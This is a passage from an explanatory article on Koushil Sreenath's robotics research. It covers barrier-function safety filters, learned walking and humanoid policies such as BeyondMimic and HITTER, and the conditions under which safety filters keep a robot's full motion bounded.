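However, the range does not start at zero, which suggests that a correction learned on a heavy robot can be wrong for a lightly loaded one. Training also failed when the real robot was half as heavy as the model, because the original controller then failed within 0.06 seconds. A barrier function guarantees safety only if the condition in the filter is accurate, and this network gave no measure of how accurate its estimates were.

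Later work addressed that gap. Fernando Castañeda, lead author of the first 2020 paper, completed his doctorate under Sreenath in 2023 and regarded Tomlin as almost a second adviser. His thesis, *Safe Control of Robotic Systems under Uncertainty* (Castaneda Garcia-Rozas, 2023), includes controllers based on Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives an uncertainty with each estimate. A filter can then leave a larger margin where it has little data. It can also check whether its data are sufficient to keep the robot safe and take new measurements if they are not.

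Gaussian process calculations slow down as data accumulate, so the thesis also includes a way to select the measurements that matter most to the current decision. Tests of this method included one on a physical cart with a swinging pole.

In 2022, Castañeda, Sastry and Sreenath also wrote a paper with Tyler Westenbroek and Agrawal on using control theory to improve learning. They built the reward from a control Lyapunov function, so that it favoured actions that brought the robot closer to its intended motion. Castaneda Garcia-Rozas reports that this allowed learning on real hardware from only a few minutes of data. The experiments included an A1 quadruped carrying a load, a more demanding test than the 2020 simulations.

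### Keeping a robot near familiar situations

A learned controller has a different weakness. It may work well in situations like those in its training data but behave unpredictably elsewhere. For example, recordings of careful driving may not include the view from the edge of the road. A small error can take a car trained on those recordings to the edge, where the controller's next command may make things worse.

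Castañeda worked on this problem with researchers at the Toyota Research Institute, where he was an intern. He published the resulting paper in 2023 with Haruki Nishimura, Rowan McAllister, Sreenath and Adrien Gaidon. It defines familiar states with a barrier function, which is positive in states that resemble the training data and negative elsewhere. The safety filter changes the learned controller's command only when the robot would otherwise leave familiar states.

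The barrier functions in Sreenath's earlier work depended on quantities such as the position of a foot. A robot that relies on a camera receives thousands of pixel values instead. The team therefore trained a neural network to compress each image into a short list of numbers and to predict how those numbers would change after a command. The barrier function and the filter both used these numbers.

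The team tested the filter in two simulated tasks, navigation with a view from above and driving with a view from the vehicle. The method needs no formula for the robot's motion and no precise list of dangerous states, which makes it useful where engineers cannot easily write down a limit. But the filter uses familiarity as a substitute for safety, so it may accept dangerous driving that appears in the recordings and block a safe manoeuvre that does not.

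Sreenath and Tomlin continued to work on learned filters. In a 2024 paper with Will Lavanakul and Jason Choi, they considered robots whose equations are unknown. At any moment, a barrier condition divides the possible commands into permitted and forbidden ones, with a flat boundary between them. Their method learns this boundary directly.

### When a safety filter makes a robot unstable

In his 2026 talk at Stanford, Sreenath discussed filters that keep a robot within a stated limit but make the rest of its motion unstable, which can happen even if the filter's model is perfect.

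A cart balancing an upright pole illustrates the problem. If the pole starts to fall towards a wall, the cart has to move towards the wall to get back under the pole. A filter based only on the cart's position will stop the cart before it hits the wall, which keeps the cart within its limit but lets the pole fall over.

The pole's motion belongs to the zero dynamics, the leftover motion that Sreenath had to keep stable when he designed MABEL's gaits. For safety filters, he presented conditions under which the robot's full state also stays bounded, so enforcing one limit does not let another part of the motion grow indefinitely.

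## From designed to learned movement: walking robots and humanoids, 2020 to 2026

The learned corrections that Sreenath's group tested in 2020 still relied on a conventional controller to run the robot. Over the same years, the group began to replace the whole controller with a policy, a learned rule that turns sensor readings into motor commands.

### How a policy learns to walk

Most walking policies now learn in simulation. Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026), in *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, describe the usual method in a review whose authors include Hae-Won Park, Sreenath's collaborator on MABEL. Many times a second, the policy receives simulated sensor readings, such as joint angles and the tilt of the body, and gives a target position for each joint. A simple motor controller turns each target into a torque:

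τ = k_p·(q_target − q) − k_d·q̇

Here q is the joint's angle, k_p its stiffness and k_d its damping. The joint behaves like a damped spring whose rest position the policy keeps moving, much like the virtual spring that let MABEL run.

The simulator computes the resulting motion and gives a reward, which might be high for walking at the requested speed and low for falling. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions with better results become more likely. Thousands of hours of simulated experience are used to train a neural network that usually has fewer than ten million adjustable numbers.

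No simulator matches a real robot exactly. Engineers reduce the mismatch by measuring how the real motors respond and adding this to the simulator. They also randomise friction, masses and other physical properties from one practice run to the next. A policy that works across the whole range will probably work on the real robot too, if the robot's true properties lie within that range. However, a gait that works on both slippery and rough floors may not be the best one for either.

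This gives a different kind of assurance from MABEL's stability calculation, which covered every sufficiently small disturbance, but only in the model and only near one repeating gait. A learned policy can handle slips and shoves that nobody wrote into an equation, but the evidence for it comes from trials. Even a policy that works only 55% of the time would succeed in all five attempts in about one of every twenty sets of five. Frey and colleagues say that how to certify legged robots' policies is an open problem, and they see a substantial gap between what the robots can do and what anyone can prove about them.

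### Cassie and the first humanoids

Sreenath's group first applied this approach to walking on Cassie, a two-legged robot without arms. Zhongyu Li led the work, with Xue Bin Peng, Pieter Abbeel, Sergey Levine and Glen Berseth among the co-authors and Sreenath as last author. *HuB*, a 2025 paper on balance by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, cites the Cassie team's conference papers on walking (2021) and jumping (2023), and a 2024 journal article on a wider range of movements. Peng, Abbeel and Levine had also worked on DeepMimic, a 2018 method that rewards simulated characters for imitating recorded human motion. DeepMimic became the starting point for much of the later humanoid work.

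Sreenath moved on to full humanoids with Ilija Radosavovic, Trevor Darrell and Jitendra Malik. Their 2024 article in *Science Robotics* used reinforcement learning. Another paper that year, *Humanoid Locomotion as Next Token Prediction*, used the training method of language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). A robot's sensor readings and motor commands also form a sequence, so a network that predicts the next command can control the robot. ML Anthology lists Sreenath as seventh of the paper's eight authors.

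This method can learn from examples of movement instead of a reward. In his talk at the University of Minnesota, Sreenath said the examples come from existing controllers, human motion capture and video. Video is plentiful but shows only the movement, not the motor commands that produced it. The talk also covered policies that use a robot's symmetry to reduce the practice it needs, and four-legged robots that shoot and keep goal in soccer.

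### BeyondMimic

Earlier projects that imitated human or animal motion often produced a policy for one task in one style. In *BeyondMimic* (2025), Liao, Truong and colleagues wanted a single method that could teach a humanoid many movements and then combine them for new tasks. They tested it on Unitree's G1 humanoid. Sreenath and Karen Liu of Stanford advised the project equally, and Sreenath's CAREER grant paid for part of the work. *Science Robotics* later published the paper, according to the references in *PASSAGE* (2026), a paper on humanoids in cluttered spaces.

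The team started with motion-capture recordings adapted to the robot's proportions. A policy earned a reward for keeping selected parts of its body close to the recording. For each of four errors, in position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation, the score was

r = exp(−e/σ²)

where e is the mean squared error and σ sets how much error is acceptable. A perfect match scores 1, and an error of size σ scores about 0.37. The team subtracted penalties for only three things: joints beyond their normal range, jerky commands and collisions between parts of the body.

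Liao and colleagues' reward compared the robot's limbs with a copy of the recording shifted to the robot's current position and heading. A real robot drifts away from the recorded path, and if the reward compared every limb with its recorded position in the room, the robot might ruin a movement while catching up.

The team also changed how much training went to each part of a recording. A three-minute dance may contain only one cartwheel, so training evenly on the whole dance spends little time on the hardest part. The team divided each recording into one-second pieces and started more practice runs shortly before the places where the robot tended to fail. On three long recordings, policies trained with this adjustment succeeded within 10,000 rounds of training, while those trained without it still failed after 30,000.

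In simulation, the method completed all 25 long recordings that the team selected from a set of 40. The test area was too small for most of these recordings, so the team ran 29 difficult clips on the real robot. The G1 did two cartwheels in a row, sprinted, danced the Charleston and spun 360 degrees in a jump. Liao and colleagues do not give success rates for these clips, so the results are good evidence of what the robot can do but not of how often it fails.

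To let an operator choose where the robot goes, rather than only have it copy a recording, the team used a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. They ran the copying policies in simulation, recorded the movements and commands, added random noise to them, and trained the network to recover the originals. In use, the network starts with noise and refines it into a short plan in 20 steps.

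An operator steers the plan with a formula for its cost. For a joystick, this is

G = ½·Σ‖v − g‖²

where v is the robot's predicted velocity at each moment of the plan and g is the velocity the joystick requests. At every refinement step, software shifts the plan in the direction that lowers G. A different formula can send the robot to a chosen point or around an obstacle. The network stays the same, whereas earlier diffusion controllers, such as the DiffuseLoco system that Sreenath's group built for four-legged robots, usually needed retraining for a new task.

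In 50 simulated runs of each test, the robot kept walking under random pushes 100% of the time and followed the joystick 80% of the time. When the network represented the robot's posture by joint angles instead of the positions of its body parts, these rates fell to 72% and 0%. The team attributes the drop to small angle errors that add up along a limb, so a foot can end up far from its planned position.

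On the real robot, the diffusion model needed a separate computer and motion-capture cameras, and it often got stuck when switching between very different skills. After a fall, or when its support frame blocked it, the robot stayed mostly still, whereas robots running reinforcement learning policies often thrash about. This makes it safer for a person to approach and lift the robot, but the method does not guarantee that the robot will stay still.

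### Table tennis

In *HITTER*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) taught a G1 to play table tennis by combining a calculated plan with a learned movement. Unlike a dancing robot, which can follow a fixed recording, the G1 had to respond to a ball that could arrive in less than half a second. Sreenath is seventh of eight authors, and Shankar Sastry, who also worked on the learned corrections of 2020, is last.

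Nine cameras measure the ball's position 360 times a second. A planner uses these measurements to estimate the ball's velocity and predict its path, accounting for air drag and the bounce. It then calculates where and when the ball will cross a fixed plane at the robot's end of the table, and how the racket must move to return it to the centre of the other side.

Suppose the ball arrives head-on at 5 m/s and has to leave at the same speed. If the impact preserves 80% of the speed at which the ball and racket approach each other, the racket must move forwards at 0.56 m/s. They then meet at 5.56 m/s and separate at 4.44 m/s, and adding the racket's 0.56 m/s gives the ball a return speed of 5 m/s.

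The planner sends the racket's target position, velocity and timing, and a place for the robot to stand, to a policy that moves all 29 joints. The policy practised ten-second series of strokes, so it had to recover its balance after each one. To make the strokes look natural, the team rewarded the policy when the robot's upper-body movements resembled two human swings on video, a forehand and a backhand.

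Dividing the work this way avoids two problems. A policy that had to learn the whole game would rarely hit the ball at first, so it would get little reward to learn from. A fully calculated controller would need an accurate model of the entire robot and its changing contact with the floor, which are much harder to model than the ball's flight.

Half a second before a stroke, the planner's average error was smaller than the racket's 7.5 cm radius. The robot returned 24 of 26 balls that people threw to it. It also sustained a 106-shot rally with a human player, which ended when the robot hit the ball into the net. Its opponent had to avoid short balls because the robot could hit only at the fixed plane. The robot also could not serve, and the planner did not account for spin. The rally shows that the robot could keep its balance and return ordinary shots repeatedly, but not that it could win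 a competitive match.

Another group (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has since worked on winning. In *From Hitter to Player*, they used self-play in simulation to train a separate policy that chooses which of nine target areas to aim for. It won 89% of points against a player that always aimed for the centre and 73% against one that aimed away from its opponent, with both sides using the same strokes. On a real G1, the system played complete 11-point games against a recreational player, still with external tracking of the ball.

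### Balance and robot soccer

Holding a difficult pose leaves less room for error than many faster movements. *HuB*, a project by Sreenath and researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere, taught the G1 to balance on one leg. Sreenath is listed tenth of eleven authors. A robot's weight is distributed differently from a person's, so copying a human pose exactly can make it fall. The team therefore used a reward that tolerated fairly large differences from the recorded human motion, and added rewards for keeping the robot's weight over its supporting foot.

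Too much tolerance also lowered the success rate. In simulations of the swallow balance, in which the robot stands on one leg with its torso horizontal, it succeeded in all 100 runs with a tolerance of 0.6 m. With a tolerance of 1.2 m, it succeeded in only 73, because it strayed further from the pose and sometimes put its free foot down.

On the real robot, the method succeeded in four of five swallow balances and all five high kicks. OmniH2O, an earlier method for copying human movement, failed all ten attempts. The gap is convincing despite the small number of trials. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that very different movements usually require retraining. BeyondMimic later performed the swallow balance with the same training settings it used for dancing and running, although the robot occasionally had to recover its balance.

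Sreenath had a more senior role in Su, Gao and colleagues (2025), *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams*, as last author and one of three equal advisers. Each four-legged robot had separate policies for walking, dribbling and kicking. Five times a second, another policy chose one of these skills and a direction, or stopped the robot.

Attackers and defenders took turns training, each side facing earlier versions of the other. The reward had no term for passing, but in two-against-one games the attackers learned to pass or run with the ball depending on what the defender did.

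In simulation, the layered system won 98.3% of 1,000 games against a stationary opponent, while a single network that controlled the joints directly won 37.5%. This comparison tests ball control more than tactics, since the opponent didn't move. The team also played two-against-one games with real robots on a 10 by 8 m field. Each robot carried its own sensors and computer, so the system needed no cameras around the field.

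### His view of guarantees and learning

At Minnesota, Sreenath presented mainly learned movement and described his work on the stability of learned policies as a "preliminary study". He gave more attention to guarantees in his February 2026 talk at Stanford, which began with safety filters and then turned to learning. In the abstract, he argued that "structure, geometry, and learning" can connect safety guarantees with expressive control.

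*CHyLL* (Teng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), on which Sreenath is last author, matches the part on geometry. A walking robot's velocities jump at each landing, and these jumps are hard for a neural network to learn. The robot's possible states are like a sheet of paper. When the path of the robot's state reaches one edge, the impact moves it to another edge. Bending the paper and gluing the two edges together lets the path cross the join without a jump. CHyLL learns a smooth representation of this kind, so it can predict the motion without detecting each impact or switching between models.

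Here mathematics describes how the states fit together, and the details of the motion are learned. In the last part of the talk, which covered methods that rely more heavily on learning, Sreenath described a model that was trained separately on walking and on handling objects and could then combine the two.

### When a filter keeps its limit but the motion grows

The talk's warning about safety filters comes from Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*. Jason Choi is first author, and Sreenath is last, after Claire Tomlin and Sastry. Their simplest example has three quantities:

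dx₁/dt = x₂
dx₂/dt = u
dx₃/dt = 3x₁ + x₂ + a·x₃

The controller chooses u, and safety requires x₁ to stay at or above zero. No limit applies to x₃, which u can influence only through x₁ and x₂. With the gains in the example, the exponential barrier condition that Sreenath developed at Carnegie Mellon becomes

u ≥ −6x₁ − 5x₂

Let μ be the amount by which u exceeds this minimum. The filter never allows μ to be negative. If μ is constant, x₁ settles at μ/6 and x₂ at zero, which leaves

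dx₃/dt = a·x₃ + μ/2

If a is −1, x₃ settles at μ/2. If a is 1, any positive x₃ keeps growing, and μ can only add to the growth. An unfiltered controller can stabilise the system in both cases, because it can make 3x₁ + x₂ negative for long enough to bring x₃ back down. The filter keeps that sum from becoming negative, so when a is 1, x₃ grows indefinitely while x₁ stays within its limit.

For more general systems with one input, let η stand for the leftover part of the state, here x₃. Choi and colleagues look for a rule μ = κ(η) that never gives a negative value and makes the following motion stable:

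dη/dt = q(η, Γ·κ(η))

The function q describes the leftover motion, and Γ converts a value of μ into the values at which the constrained quantities settle. Provided the functions are smooth enough and the system starts in a suitable safe state, they prove that the full state can stay bounded if:

- the rule brings η to a steady value exponentially fast from any starting point;
- this stabilising effect is strong enough compared with the influence of the constrained quantities on η;
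- the slowest decay rate in the barrier condition is large enough for those quantities to keep up with the rule.

The controller must also follow the rule, because the theorem does not cover every command the filter would allow. For a linear system with one input, a suitable rule exists only if the leftover motion is stable on its own, as it is in the example when a is −1.

A simulated cart with a pole shows why the decay rate matters. An ordinary filter kept the pole within 60 degrees of upright, but the cart drifted away. With a stabilising rule, the cart still drifted at a decay rate of 2, but everything stayed bounded at a rate of 10. A high rate may require a large force, and the theory assumes that the motors can supply it, so this would need to be checked before applying the result to a real robot.

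Other researchers are working on the same problem. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) says that boundedness under these filters is still hard to prove. *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) removes the difficulty for some linear systems by choosing a barrier function whose value and derivatives determine the whole state. This leaves no other part of the state that could grow without bound, although a fast barrier response can require an equally aggressive main controller.

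### Barrier functions in training

Barrier functions can also shape what a policy learns. Yang, Werner and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology used them this way in *CBF-RL* (2025). The group included Aaron Ames, who had worked with Sreenath on both walking and barrier functions. During training, a filter corrected the policy's unsafe commands, and the reward favored commands that needed no correction. The trained policy then ran without the filter on a real G1, which avoided obstacles and climbed stairs. Removing the filter saves computation on the robot, but nothing then guarantees that the policy will stay within the safety limit in situations it has not learned to handle.

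Paredes and Hereid (2026), in *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction*, kept a filter while the robot walked. Ayonga Hereid had worked with Sreenath on the stepping-stone simulations of 2016. In the new study, a policy chose where a simulated Digit humanoid should put its foot, and a simple pendulum model predicted the robot's state at the next landing. The filter adjusted the foothold as little as possible to satisfy

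B_next ≥ (1 − γ)·B_now

where B is the safety margin and γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.2, for example, the margin can shrink by at most a fifth in one step.

In the test with repeated pushes, the robot exceeded its limits less often than with an unconstrained policy, but its sideways speed varied more. The proof covers only the pendulum model. The full robot can still exceed a limit when its motion differs from the prediction, so Paredes and Hereid used simulation to judge its safety.
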